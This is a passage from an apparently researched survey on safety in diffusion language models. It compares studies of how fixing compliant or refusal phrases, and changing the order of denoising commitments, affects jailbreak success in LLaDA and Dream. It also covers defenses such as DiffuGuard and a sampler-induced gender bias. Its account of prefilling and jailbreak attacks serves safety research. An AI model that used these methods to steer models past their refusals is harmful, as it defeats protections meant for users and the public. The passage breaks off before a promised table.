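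Anthropic also prevents users of its newest models from editing the context around the model's earlier reasoning. *Preserved thinking* explains that this is meant to protect against distillation, where someone trains another model on Claude's output, so the change is not evidence of concern about refusals.

Other companies still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* includes it as a beta feature for both the reply and the reasoning before it. Huawei Cloud documented a similar option for models on its platform in August 2026. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* lists protection against jailbreaks as one use, since a developer can set a cautious opening as easily as a harmful one. For open-weight models, a company's restrictions on its own service make little difference, because anyone who runs the model can choose its first words.

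## How early denoising steps settle refusal in diffusion models

In a left-to-right model, the first words of a reply are also the model's first decisions, so Qi and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether an opening matters because of its position or because it is fixed early. Researchers can test position and timing separately with a masked diffusion model, by fixing a phrase anywhere in the reply before the first denoising step or by fixing the same word at an earlier or later step.

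In ordinary use, early positions mostly coincide with early denoising steps. Wang and colleagues found that when LLaDA and Dream answered harmful requests, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction in the first 8% of denoising steps and within the first 2% to 8% of positions. Real models seem to favor refusal words almost from the start, unlike the model in the invented example, which filled in "can't" last when writing "I can't help with that".

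LLaDA also fills in the rest of a reply in nearly reading order. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) had it write 128 tokens in 32 steps, and the average position of the newly filled tokens rose almost linearly with the step, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. There were local exceptions, such as a reply in which LLaDA filled in "sorry" before the "I am" that precedes it. In an extended version of the paper, Xie and colleagues report the same tendency in Dream and in MMaDA, a diffusion model that handles text and images.

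### One phrase in five places

Wang and colleagues gave the harmful requests from StrongREJECT to the base and aligned versions of LLaDA and Dream, with 128 tokens for each reply. Before the first denoising step, they fixed either a refusal phrase or a compliant phrase at one of five positions in the reply, and the model filled in everything before and after it. The table gives the attack success rates.

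| Model | Fixed phrase | No phrase | Position 1 | Position 16 | Position 32 | Position 64 | Position 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, aligned | Compliant | 1.29% | 93.93% | 71.88% | 51.12% | 38.34% | 29.71% |
| Dream, aligned | Compliant | 1.92% | 74.12% | 31.63% | 20.45% | 5.11% | 5.11% |
| LLaDA, base | Compliant | 86.26% | 94.57% | 93.29% | 91.05% | 85.94% | 88.82% |
| Dream, base | Compliant | 66.45% | 93.29% | 88.18% | 84.35% | 73.80% | 70.29% |
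| LLaDA, aligned | Refusal | 1.29% | 0.32% | 0.64% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 1.92% |
| Dream, aligned | Refusal | 1.92% | 0.00% | 0.32% | 0.32% | 1.92% | 1.92% |
| LLaDA, base | Refusal | 86.26% | 7.67% | 16.61% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream, base | Refusal | 66.45% | 10.86% | 24.60% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

Refusal and compliant phrases both had the most effect at the start, but in LLaDA a phrase three quarters of the way along still had a large effect, since the model had yet to fill the blanks before it. A refusal phrase at position 96 cut the base LLaDA's rate by about half. A compliant phrase in the same place left the rate almost unchanged, so the disruption of having any fixed phrase there does not explain the drop.

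Late phrases had much less effect on Dream, possibly because it began as a left-to-right model. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The fixed phrase may work as evidence about what kind of reply the model is writing, as it seems to in left-to-right models. If so, the table also shows how strong that evidence is. The compliant phrase multiplied the aligned LLaDA's odds of a harmful reply by about 1,180 at position 1 and by about 32 at position 96. For Dream, the figures were about 146 and 2.8.

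Part of this decline may come from the space available. A compliant phrase at position 96 leaves at most 33 positions for itself and any harmful text that follows, while a refusal phrase there leaves 95 positions before it for a harmful answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an aligned model opened with a refusal and gave harmful instructions only after the fixed phrase. In another, a base model put most of its reply before the refusal. The judge labels the whole reply, so a lower rate may mean that there was less room for harmful text, not that the phrase had less influence on each word.

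Wang and colleagues conclude from the table that early commitments affect safety wherever they appear in the reply. But every phrase was in place before step 1, so the table cannot show that a later commitment would have had less effect, or how often a model would make such a commitment on its own. A model that fills in its replies in close to reading order would rarely begin with a phrase at position 96.

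All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues caution that newer and more complex designs may behave differently. One such design is DiffusionGemma, which can revise tokens it has already accepted.

### The same word at different steps

In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of a refusal word affects LLaDA's response to adversarial requests, which are harmful requests worded to get around safety training. The model wrote 128 tokens in 64 steps, and in separate runs they set the first position to "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The attack success rate fell most when they intervened early. They estimated the advantage of intervening early rather than midway at about 22.6%.

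Some of this advantage comes from how many positions are still unfilled. At two tokens per step, LLaDA has filled none of the 128 positions when step 1 begins and 62 when step 32 begins. Since it fills them in nearly reading order, most of those 62 will be in the first half of the reply. Putting "Sorry" at the front at step 32 cannot remove the text the model has already written.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of fixing the opening from the start. A compliant opening raised LLaDA's attack success rate on plain harmful requests by 76.9%, and opening with "Sorry" lowered its rate on adversarial requests by 24.3%. The 24.3% is either a relative change or comes from a different setup, because the rate on adversarial requests in their main results was 23.95%, which cannot fall by 24.3 percentage points.

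Wang and colleagues ran a similar test that stayed closer to the model's normal behavior. They took 100 harmful requests, some plain and some adversarial, and chose one step between 1 and 64 to intervene. If "sorry" or "can't" was already the top prediction at some blank position, they committed it there immediately. Otherwise they changed nothing. In the base models, this lowered the attack success rate at the earliest steps and made little difference after step 8. In the aligned models, the benefit disappeared by about steps 16 to 32.

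The model already favored the word, so this intervention is less artificial than forcing a phrase. But intervening at a late step may have had less effect partly because fewer replies still had a blank where a refusal word was the top prediction. The word's position could also differ between steps. Li and colleagues' test has neither problem, and it also suggests that earlier steps have more effect.

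Compliant words may still affect the answer after the early steps. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* reports that a compliant word appearing at an intermediate step can steer even an aligned model toward a harmful answer.

### Refusal words that fade

Wang and colleagues studied aligned models' step-by-step predictions to learn why the models sometimes fail to commit to early refusal words, even though these words may make a reply safer. They first listed refusal tokens by comparing each aligned model with its base version over the first eight steps and eight positions. The list contained the tokens whose probability had risen most, excluding those also common in replies to programming problems.

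In the first 16 positions of each reply, they then recorded whether a listed token was ever the top prediction and whether the model committed to it. They also measured the longest run of consecutive steps before commitment in which the listed tokens' combined probability stayed above a threshold of about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream.

| Aligned model and outcome | Refusal token was a top prediction | Model committed to a refusal token | Average length of longest run |
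|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

In nearly every unsafe answer, a refusal token was temporarily the top prediction at some position, but the model committed to a different token. Wang and colleagues infer that these failures occur more because refusal signals are too weak or brief to last until the model commits than because the signals are missing. They therefore designed a decoding method that commits to persistent refusal tokens early.

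The 98% probably overstates how close the models came to refusing. The ten highest-ranked tokens on LLaDA's list include "but", "information" and "provide", and Dream's include "really" and "information". A harmful answer could easily contain any of these, and programming problems are a poor test of which words are common in ordinary prose. A case also counted toward the 98% if just one listed token ranked first once, at any of 16 positions.

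The difference in run length is a correlation, and the cause could work in either direction. A run ends when the model fills the position, so committing early to compliant words shortens the refusal runs. The requests probably differed too, because the aligned LLaDA answered only 1.29% of the plain StrongREJECT requests unsafely, so most of the unsafe answers in this analysis probably came from adversarial requests. The test of committing "sorry" or "can't" early is better evidence that the timing itself matters.

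Compliant words predicted early can also disappear. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliant fragments in the early steps were often replaced by a refusal later. The standard decoder never changes a filled position, so these fragments were presumably predictions the model had not yet committed to. Experiments that force the model to keep a word may therefore exaggerate how much early steps settle in normal use.

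### Confidence order and random order

Li and colleagues also compared two commitment policies on the same weights, without forcing any words. One policy fills the highest-confidence positions first, and the other picks positions at random. The table gives attack success rates for several kinds of adversarial test, followed by accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Test | LLaDA, confidence | LLaDA, random | Dream, confidence | Dream, random |
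|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak requests | 23.95% | 20.65% | 3.30% | 2.30% |
| AutoDAN attack | 39.23% | 29.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PAD attack | 93.65% | 88.65% | 99.23% | 96.35% |
| DIJA attack | 98.65% | 95.96% | 99.23% | 79.23% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.68% | 63.91% | 77.48% | 70.58% |

Random order had the lower attack success rate in every test where the rate could fall. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, LLaDA's rate fell by 3.3 percentage points. *DiffuGuard*'s introduction gives a difference of about 10.3% on this dataset, which does not match the detailed results.

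To explain the difference, Li and colleagues measured word probabilities inside LLaDA during the first three steps. With adversarial requests, refusal words and compliant words both had high probabilities in a late layer, but at different positions. In their account, the confidence rule chooses the compliant word if it is slightly more probable, and the refusal word is then no longer likely to appear. Random selection sometimes fills the refusal word's position first. They measured only five examples per type of request.

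Random order also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so they may have produced fewer usable harmful answers because they wrote less coherently, without refusing any more often. LLaDA's mathematics accuracy and its attack success rate on WildJailbreak both fell by about 14% of their original values, and text from all four diffusion models tested became less fluent as the order became more random. This explanation is less convincing for Dream under the DIJA attack, where the attack success rate fell by 20% of its original value and mathematics accuracy by only 9%.

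*A2D* (2025) compared five commitment orders and found that Dream's attack success rate was unusually low on two attacks when it committed tokens from right to left. This was because the model produced mostly end-of-text tokens, not because it refused. Comparisons of commitment policies therefore need to separate refusals from empty or broken replies.

Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared left-to-right and diffusion sampling in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*. They concluded more broadly that the choice between the two plays a central role in refusal, separate from what the network has learned. Li and colleagues' results support the idea that sampling has its own effect, since the weights stayed the same. But on WildJailbreak that effect was small compared with the difference between models. Changing the sampling policy moved LLaDA's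 rate by 3.3 points and Dream's by 1 point, while the two models differed by more than 20 points under the same confidence rule.

### The dispute over middle tokens

Wang and colleagues found that a fixed phrase has the most effect at the start of a reply. Xie and colleagues instead found that the attack success rate rose as they moved a fixed compliant phrase later in LLaDA's replies, and they concluded that the middle tokens matter most for safety. The two groups' experiments differed in several respects.

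| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned models | LLaDA and Dream | LLaDA |
| Harmful requests | StrongREJECT | 100 from AdvBench |
| Positions of the phrase | 1, 16, 32, 64 and 96 | 1, 40, 80, 120 and 160 |
| Type of compliant phrase | The same phrase everywhere | Agreement at the start, a move to the next step of a procedure elsewhere |
| Judge | Llama-Guard-3-8B, safe or unsafe | GPT-4.1, harmful if above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
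| Attack success rate as the phrase moves later | Falls | Rises |

The most serious problem with Xie and colleagues' comparison is that the phrase changes along with its position. A phrase that merely agrees to help can be followed by almost anything, including a refusal, while a phrase that introduces the next step implies that the reply has already given earlier steps. A higher rate in the middle could therefore come from the wording, the position or both. But the wording cannot explain a further rise between positions 40 and 160, because the phrases there all came from the same set.

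Reply length may help explain that rise. Xie and colleagues note that replies with a fixed opening were short, and that the model often began by agreeing and then quickly refused. A phrase at position 160 makes a short reply unlikely, because the model has to fill the 159 positions before it. Their judge also gives higher scores to complete and specific instructions, so it favors longer replies, which a simple safe-or-unsafe label does not.

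The two teams disagree most about the effect of a compliant opening. When Wang and colleagues put a compliant phrase at position 1, the aligned LLaDA gave harmful answers 93.93% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues describe frequent returns to refusal. Li and colleagues found that a compliant opening raised the rate of harmful answers by 76.9%, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' result.

Differences between judges could explain part of this gap, but their effect probably isn't in the direction needed. When Li and colleagues compared judges on LLaDA's replies to WildJailbreak, Llama-Guard-3-8B rated 7.75% harmful, GPT-4o-mini 23.95% and human reviewers 22.50%. Wang and colleagues' judge therefore seems more likely to miss harmful answers than to flag harmless ones. In their own check on a different set of adversarial requests, it flagged 8% of LLaDA's replies, while two people flagged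 12% and 14%.

Xie and colleagues also trained one copy of LLaDA to place a refusal between tokens 20 and 60, and another to place it at the start. They tested both with eight attacks on AdvBench requests. By their own judge, attack success rates were 65% to 80% for the original model, 22% to 36% for the copy trained to refuse at the start, and 4% to 14% for the copy trained to refuse in the middle. Dream showed a similar pattern.

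This is good evidence that training the middle of a reply can help, but it does not show that the middle matters most when no one interferes with the reply. Many attacks change how a reply begins, so they are less able to displace a refusal placed elsewhere. When Xie and colleagues redirected three of the attacks at the middle tokens, the attacks still succeeded only 4% to 5% of the time. They had already found that the middle is hard to control through the prompt. An optimized prompt made the original LLaDA produce a chosen phrase at the first position in 33% of cases, but at the thirtieth in only 2%.

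Wang and colleagues' experiment is the better test of position because it keeps the phrase the same and covers two models. Neither experiment holds constant the amount of text that can follow the phrase. Despite their disagreement, both teams observed aligned models that refused at the start of a reply and then gave harmful content after a compliant phrase later in it. An opening refusal does not guarantee a safe answer in a diffusion model, as Lyu and colleagues also found for left-to-right models.

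### Signals before the first commitment

Even the earliest refusal word may partly reflect something already present in the network. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained two linear classifiers to detect attacks from the aligned LLaDA's internal activity before it had filled in any tokens. One was trained on the activity at the prompt and the other on the activity at the blank reply positions. Each classifier caught some attacks that the other missed.

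The average attack success rate was 63.29% without a detector, 11.27% with the prompt classifier alone and 3.31% with the combined detector. On standard tests of ordinary tasks, the combined detector refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests on average. The blank positions therefore contain useful information about an attack before the model has filled any of them, so that information does not originate with the first refusal word.

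However, detecting an attack is different from predicting a refusal. LLaDA's internal activity contained signs of these attacks, but without the detector it still gave harmful answers to most of them. The model's choices in the first few steps could still determine whether that information affects the reply.

Rahimi and colleagues found related signs later in the process. They tracked internal activity linked to refusal at each step. They describe harmful replies with "incomplete internal recovery", in which this activity moves partway back toward refusal but the text shows no sign of it. A detector built on this signal also worked on attacks outside its training data. The fading refusal words that Wang and colleagues reported may be a visible form of the same process, but no one has yet compared the two measurements on the same replies.

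## How a commitment rule can add bias to a model's text

In refusal experiments, it is hard to separate a model's own probabilities from the effect of the sampler, the program that draws tokens and commits them. Short stories make this easier because the protagonist's gender usually depends on one word, and researchers can read that word's probabilities before the model writes anything. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, LLaDA initially gave a 66% probability that the manager in a story would be a woman, but with its default sampler it wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories.

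*Who Gets Unmasked?* calls this kind of gap sampler-induced bias. To get the starting probability, the researchers ran the model once on the prompt and a row of blanks. They found the early position where gendered pronouns had the highest total probability and calculated the female share of that total. A similar estimate covering every position differed by an average of about 5 percentage points from the pronoun shares in stories sampled as exactly as possible. Sampling noise alone would produce a difference of about 3 points.

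The starting probabilities already contain stereotypes. Across 60 occupations, LLaDA's starting probabilities of a female protagonist correlated at 0.80 with women's share of each occupation in the United States. To measure how much bias the sampler adds, the researchers compared the log odds of a female protagonist in the finished stories with the log odds at the start. A slope of 1 means the stories follow the model's probabilities, and a higher slope means they exaggerate them. LLaDA's default sampler had a slope of 1.80, which by itself would turn a 70% share into 82%.

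The manager is an extreme case. The overall fit, which also includes a general shift toward men, would turn a starting probability of 66% into about 60%.

### Why less likely draws get lost

LLaDA's default policy draws a token at every blank and commits the draws with the highest probabilities. To be committed, a less likely token therefore has to be drawn and then outrank draws at other positions. In one step of a real story, the position that drew "She" ranked 25th of 28. It would have ranked third if the policy had used the probability of each position's most likely token instead of the token drawn.

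Suppose a text has two blanks left, and at each step the sampler draws a word for every remaining blank but commits only the draw with the highest probability. One blank is a pronoun, with probabilities of 0.6 for "he" and 0.4 for "she", and the draw at the other blank has a probability of 0.5. If the sampler draws "he", it commits "he". If it draws "she", it commits the other word first, then draws the pronoun again in the last step and commits the result. Assuming the other word does not change the pronoun's probabilities, the text gets "he" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 and "she" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

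*Who Gets Unmasked?* proves a general version. For any two tokens v and w at the same position,

Pr(v) / Pr(w) = [q(v) / q(w)] · Γ

Γ = [S₁a₁(v) + S₂a₂(v) + …] / [S₁a₁(w) + S₂a₂(w) + …]

Here q(v) is the probability of drawing v, S_t is the probability that the position is still blank at step t, and a_t(v) is the probability that the sampler keeps v after drawing it at step t. The proof sums over steps the probability that the position is still blank and the sampler draws v and keeps it, which is S_t · q(v) · a_t(v) at step t. In the example, Γ is (1 + 0.4) / (0 + 0.4) = 3.5, which raises the odds of "he" from 1.5 to 5.25.

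If the sampler is more likely to keep more probable draws, Γ is at least 1 in favor of the more probable token. The proof assumes that words committed elsewhere do not change q or a_t, which is only roughly true of real text.

The researchers estimated Γ for LLaDA at about 2.3 by comparing how often the sampler kept more likely and less likely pronouns at positions with similar confidence. At that value, an option with a 40% chance drops to 22%, because the odds against it rise from 1.5 to 3.45. They estimated Γ at about 50 (95% interval 21 to 185) for an optional Dream policy that scores draws by their sharpened probabilities.

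### Choosing the position before the draw

A sampler can avoid this tilt by choosing a position without using the token drawn there. The chance of keeping a draw is then the same for every token, so Γ is 1. In LLaDA, this means changing one line of code to score each position by its most likely token instead of the drawn one.

At a temperature of 0.5, with two tokens per step, the change lowered the slope from 1.80 to 1.53 in LLaDA and from 2.97 to 2.33 in Dream. Much of the remaining exaggeration came from the low temperature, which sharpens the probabilities before the draw. With exact sampling and one token per step, the slopes were 1.01 in LLaDA and 1.11 in Dream. The size of the improvement in LLaDA is uncertain, since it was 0.28 when a language model labeled the protagonists' gender but 0.15, with an interval that included zero, when a program counted pronouns. In a sample of stories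 with disputed labels, people agreed with the language model 72% of the time and with the program 23%.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. It makes unlikely draws more common, but the default policy still rejects most of them. The table gives LLaDA's slopes with two tokens per step and the fluency of its stories, on a scale of 1 to 5, when it chose positions first.

| Temperature | Slope, default policy | Slope, position chosen first | Fluency, position chosen first |
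|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

Choosing positions first brings the slope to 1 at a temperature between 0.7 and 1, but by then the text is poor. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* uses a toy model to show how little raising the temperature changes the default policy's output. The model has 128 independent positions and 20 possible tokens, one of which is about twice as likely as each of the others. At infinite temperature, the other 19 tokens make up 95% of draws but only about 15% of the finished text.

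Hayakawa, Takida and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying MaskGIT Sampler and Beyond*, had already proved that MaskGIT's version of this policy acts much like a lower temperature when many positions are blank and the model fills few per step. The effect can also build up if a model repeatedly learns from its own output. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a toy system of eight linked positions in which seven became nearly deterministic after four rounds.

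DiffusionGemma should not have this bias, because it ranks positions by entropy, which does not depend on the token drawn. But according to Engels and colleagues, its finished canvas takes the most likely token at every position, which also favors the more likely option.

### Words that settle the pronoun in advance

The tilt alone cannot explain the result for the manager, because it should have made a woman more likely than 66%. The order in which the model writes also has an effect. If the model first commits the words it is most confident about, much of the story may be in place before the first pronoun, and those words change the pronoun's probabilities.

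*Who Gets Unmasked?* measured this bias on prompts where the initial probability of a female protagonist was between 40% and 60%. When LLaDA filled the positions it was most confident about first, the share of female protagonists was about 14 percentage points below an even split, whether or not the policy took the sampled token into account. Filling positions in random order produced no such shift.

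To test whether the earlier words were responsible, the researchers had LLaDA write stories in each order and stopped it just before the first gendered word. They then had it finish every partial story in both orders. The table covers the same balanced prompts.

| Order before the first gendered word | Order afterwards | Male protagonists |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Confidence | 72% |
| Confidence | Random | 69% |
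| Random | Confidence | 60% |
| Random | Random | 49% |

When LLaDA finished the stories in random order, 69% of those begun in confidence order had a male protagonist, compared with 49% of those begun in random order. The words already written therefore caused much of the shift, though which words did so is less clear. Titles and nouns such as "Mr" sometimes came first and were almost always male, but delaying them along with the pronouns removed only a small part of the shift.

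The manager's reversal probably involved both effects. Early words can make "he" the more likely pronoun, and the tilt then favors "he". In about a third of the LLaDA steps examined where any of several positions could have supplied the first pronoun, the more likely gender had changed since the start, mostly from female to male.

Order can matter here even if the model's probabilities are exact, because the model wrote these stories at a low temperature and two tokens per step. The effect in LLaDA shrank as the temperature rose toward 1. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) describes a similar process in code, where a model first fills in the words it is confident about in the body of a function. Those words favor one solution before the model reaches the word that should decide which solution to use.

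Generating more tokens per step, which is faster, made the shift toward male protagonists larger. On balanced prompts, the share of male protagonists under LLaDA's default policy rose from 55% with one token per step to 80% with four. In Dream, it rose from 67% with two tokens per step to 80% with four. But Dream shifted toward men even when it generated tokens in random order, so the evidence that order causes the shift comes mainly from LLaDA.

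Confidence order does not increase every kind of bias. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) asked LLaDA questions about two people without giving enough information to choose between them. Their bias score is the share of answers that follow a stereotype minus the share that go against it. LLaDA always picked the most likely token, so the tilt could not arise, but the score still ranged from 0.095 to 0.153 across 24 settings. Random order scored at least as high as confidence order in all 12 matched comparisons. The differences were tiny with one token per step. The largest difference came at a faster setting, where a third of the random-order replies had no usable answer.

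### Fork-First Sampling

*Who Gets Unmasked?* proposes deciding the protagonist's gender before the model writes anything else. The method, Fork-First Sampling, has five steps:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and a row of blanks. If it predicts fewer than half a gendered pronoun for the whole text, generate the text as usual.
2. Find the early position with the most pronoun probability and read the shares for "she", "he" and "they" there.
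3. Choose a target. The faithful mode keeps the model's own shares, while the fair mode leaves the share for "they" unchanged and divides the rest equally between "she" and "he".
4. Draw one group at random from the target, and place its subject pronoun at the early position where such a pronoun is most likely.
5. Let any ordinary sampler fill in the rest.

The extra run adds about 2% to the computation for a 48-step story. The table compares the method with alternatives in LLaDA. The third column shows how far the overall share of female protagonists is from 50%.

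| Method | Slope | Distance from 50% | Change in fluency | Stories that remark on the protagonist's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 1.80 | 11.6 points | 0 | 0.3% |
| Position chosen first | 1.53 | 8.7 points | −0.59 | 0.6% |
| Instruction not to infer gender from the job | 1.28 | 10.6 points | −0.03 | 0.2% |
| Gender stated in the prompt, half each | 0.01 | 0.4 points | −0.55 | 3.4% |
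| Fork-First, faithful | 1.04 | not applicable | +0.45 | 0.3% |
| Fork-First, fair | 0.03 | 0.6 points | +0.42 | 0.3% |

The fair mode aims for a slope of 0, which means that every occupation has the same share of women. Stating the gender in the prompt also achieves this, but LLaDA then wrote less fluently and more often treated the gender as unusual. With Fork-First Sampling, 99% of LLaDA's protagonists and 98% of Dream's had the chosen gender. On balanced prompts with four tokens per step, the default policy made 80% of protagonists male, compared with 51% to 52% for Fork-First Sampling.

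The method also worked on survey questions. At temperature 1, LLaDA's default policy gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 13.6% of questions where the model's probability for that answer was 70% or less. Choosing the position first reduced this share to 2.8%, and drawing the answer letter in advance reduced it to 0.8%.

Someone still has to identify the decision that matters and choose its target. The faithful mode preserves any stereotype in the model's probabilities, and the fair mode depends on a judgment about what is fair. The decision must also be a choice among words or symbols that the researchers can list in advance, which would be difficult for names. Some biases come from the model itself. When a text used the pronoun "xe" for someone, LLaDA's probabilities favored the wrong pronoun 96% of the time, and its default sampler wrote the wrong one 95% of the time. Placing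 the first "xe" in advance cut the error rate for the remaining pronouns to 58%.

### What carries over to refusal

The tilt favors whichever token is more likely, so it does not necessarily make a model less safe. If the only candidates are one refusal word and one compliant word, a Γ of 2.3 would raise a 60% chance of the refusal word to 78% and lower a 40% chance to 22%. LLaDA's default policy could therefore strengthen refusals of plain harmful requests and weaken them when an adversarial request has already made compliance more likely than refusal.

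A refusal is more vulnerable when the model can word it in several ways. In the earlier invented example, with "Yes" at 0.4 and three refusal words at 0.2 each, a tilt of 2.3 toward "Yes" would cut the chance of a refusal from 60% to 39%. *Who Gets Unmasked?* did not measure Γ for refusal words.

Order alone seems to matter little for plain requests. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion models with greedy choice, which removes the bias a commitment rule can add. With no text fixed in the reply, the average rate of harmful answers was between 0% and 2% under all six orders, though a difference between orders would be hard to detect at rates this low. Earlier words also have less time to influence a refusal than to influence the first pronoun of a story. LLaDA commits that pronoun at around step 11 of 48, or about 23% of the way through, whereas Wang and colleagues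 most often found refusal words among its top predictions in the first 8% of steps.

Fork-First Sampling would need a different kind of target for refusals. A 50% target can apply to every story, but a model should refuse nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. The faithful mode would reproduce the model's existing tendency to comply, so a separate system would have to judge the request before choosing the word.

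## Changing the order of commitments to make output safer

The two teams that measured refusal words in LLaDA and Dream each designed a decoding method that needs no retraining, and the methods seem to take opposite approaches. Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, from Wang and colleagues, makes a model commit to a refusal word sooner. DiffuGuard, from Li and colleagues, makes early commitments partly random, then blanks and rewrites most of the reply if the prompt looks like an attack.

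### Committing to a refusal word early

Refusal-Aware Early Commitment covers the first eight positions of a reply during the first eight denoising steps. At each blank position i and step t, it adds up the model's probabilities for two lists of tokens. R_i(t) is the total for refusal tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot", and C_i(t) is the total for ten compliance tokens such as "Yes" and "First". A position qualifies if

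R_i(t) ≥ τ and R_i(t) ≥ C_i(t) + δ

and at least one refusal token is among the ten likeliest tokens there. When a position qualifies at three steps in a row, the decoder fills it with the likeliest refusal token, in addition to the tokens it would normally commit. It can do this at most twice per reply.

The thresholds are low enough that the decoder can write a refusal word even when that word is unlikely. The margin δ is 0.001, and τ is 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream. Suppose that at some position LLaDA gives the refusal tokens a total probability of 0.7%, the ten compliance tokens 0.5%, and words on neither list the other 98.8%. If a refusal token is in the top ten and these conditions hold for three steps, the decoder writes a refusal word there.

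The table gives attack success rates with and without the method, followed by accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on sorting news stories by topic (AGNews). DIJA is an attack designed for diffusion models.

| Test | LLaDA, usual policy | LLaDA, early refusal | Dream, usual policy | Dream, early refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% | 1.60% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.63% | 6.71% | 3.83% | 0.96% |
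| JailbreakBench | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 0.00% |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 54.66% | 54.44% | 29.34% | 29.10% |
| AGNews accuracy | 82.30% | 82.20% | 87.80% | 87.30% |

LLaDA did worse only on StrongREJECT, by one harmful answer out of 313. Most of the improvements on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench are also only a few answers. HarmBench provides better evidence because its rates of harmful answers started higher and fell further. It is also a fairer test, since Wang and colleagues used the other two to build their word lists.

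They also varied the method's settings on the 100 JailbreakBench requests with DIJA. LLaDA's rate of harmful answers was 8% without the method and 6% with it. Replacing the refusal list with random tokens gave 9%, and replacing it with compliance tokens gave 12%, so the benefit seems to come from the words on the list rather than from committing to something early. Dropping the three-step requirement gave 7%, only one more harmful answer than the full method.

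The 5% rate when the method covered only the first two steps casts doubt on the other results. The method needs three qualifying steps in a row before it acts, so under the published procedure it could not have acted in that run. Either the run used different settings, or chance alone can shift the result by three answers, which is more than the improvement from 8% to 6%.

### Adding randomness, then repairing

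DiffuGuard's first stage changes how the decoder ranks blank positions. At step n of N, each position gets the score

s_i = (1 − α_n) · p_i + α_n · r_i

α_n = α₀ · (1 − (n − 1) / (N − 1))

where p_i is the model's confidence in its predicted token and r_i is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The decoder commits the positions with the highest scores. The weight on randomness, α_n, starts at α₀ and falls steadily to zero, so the last step uses confidence alone. Li and colleagues set α₀ to 0.3 for LLaDA and 0.7 for Dream.

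Suppose one position predicts a compliant word with a probability of 0.9, another predicts "sorry" with 0.7, and the decoder fills one position per step. A decoder that fills the most confident position first always chooses the compliant word. DiffuGuard adds randomness to this choice, so in the first step the decoder chooses "sorry" about 14% of the time with LLaDA's setting and 42% with Dream's. The randomness weakens over the steps, and by about 44% of the way through LLaDA's, it is too weak to reverse a gap of this size.

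The second stage, which Li and colleagues call audit and repair, begins with a comparison of two prompts. One is the harmful request by itself, and the other is the same request inside the attacker's text. The audit averages the model's activations for each and calculates

D = 1 − cos(h_request, h_prompt)

which is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. If D is at least 0.1, the decoder blanks a random 90% of the first block it has written and fills it again in eight extra steps. During this repair, no position may take the same token as before. In the main tests on LLaDA, the first block was the whole 128-token reply.

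The audit uses activations from the first denoising step, so it detects signs of an attack in the prompt without checking whether the reply is harmful. It also needs the original request separated from the attacker's text. Researchers who built the attack have the two separately, but a deployed system would have to work out which text is which.

### How opposite advice can lead to the same refusal

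Both methods can preserve a refusal that would be lost if the model committed tokens in order of confidence. Early commitment fixes "sorry" in place before compliant words elsewhere in the reply displace it, if refusal tokens rank highest at that position for three steps in a row. In LLaDA's unsafe answers, the longest run of refusal signals averaged more than six steps, so there is often enough time to commit the refusal. DiffuGuard instead gives "sorry" some chance of being committed first, from step 1 onwards.

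Early commitment directly favors refusal, though it doesn't stop the usual policy from committing a compliant word in the same step. DiffuGuard's randomness treats all words alike. If "sorry" had a confidence of 0.9 and the compliant word 0.7, there would be the same 14% chance of losing a refusal that confidence order would have kept. Randomness should therefore help mainly when an attack has already given a compliant word higher confidence than a refusal.

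### What reordering contributes to DiffuGuard

Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard cut the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across six attacks and four models. That reduction includes the effect of Self-reminder, an existing defense that adds an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Averaging their results for each combination separates the effects of the two defenses.

| Defense | Average attack success rate |
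|---|---|
| None | 47.9% |
| Self-reminder only | 33.1% |
| DiffuGuard only | 27.8% |
| Both | 14.7% |

Most of DiffuGuard's effect comes from the repair stage. In the next table, "reordering" means using the random scores without the repair stage, and the last row gives accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems.

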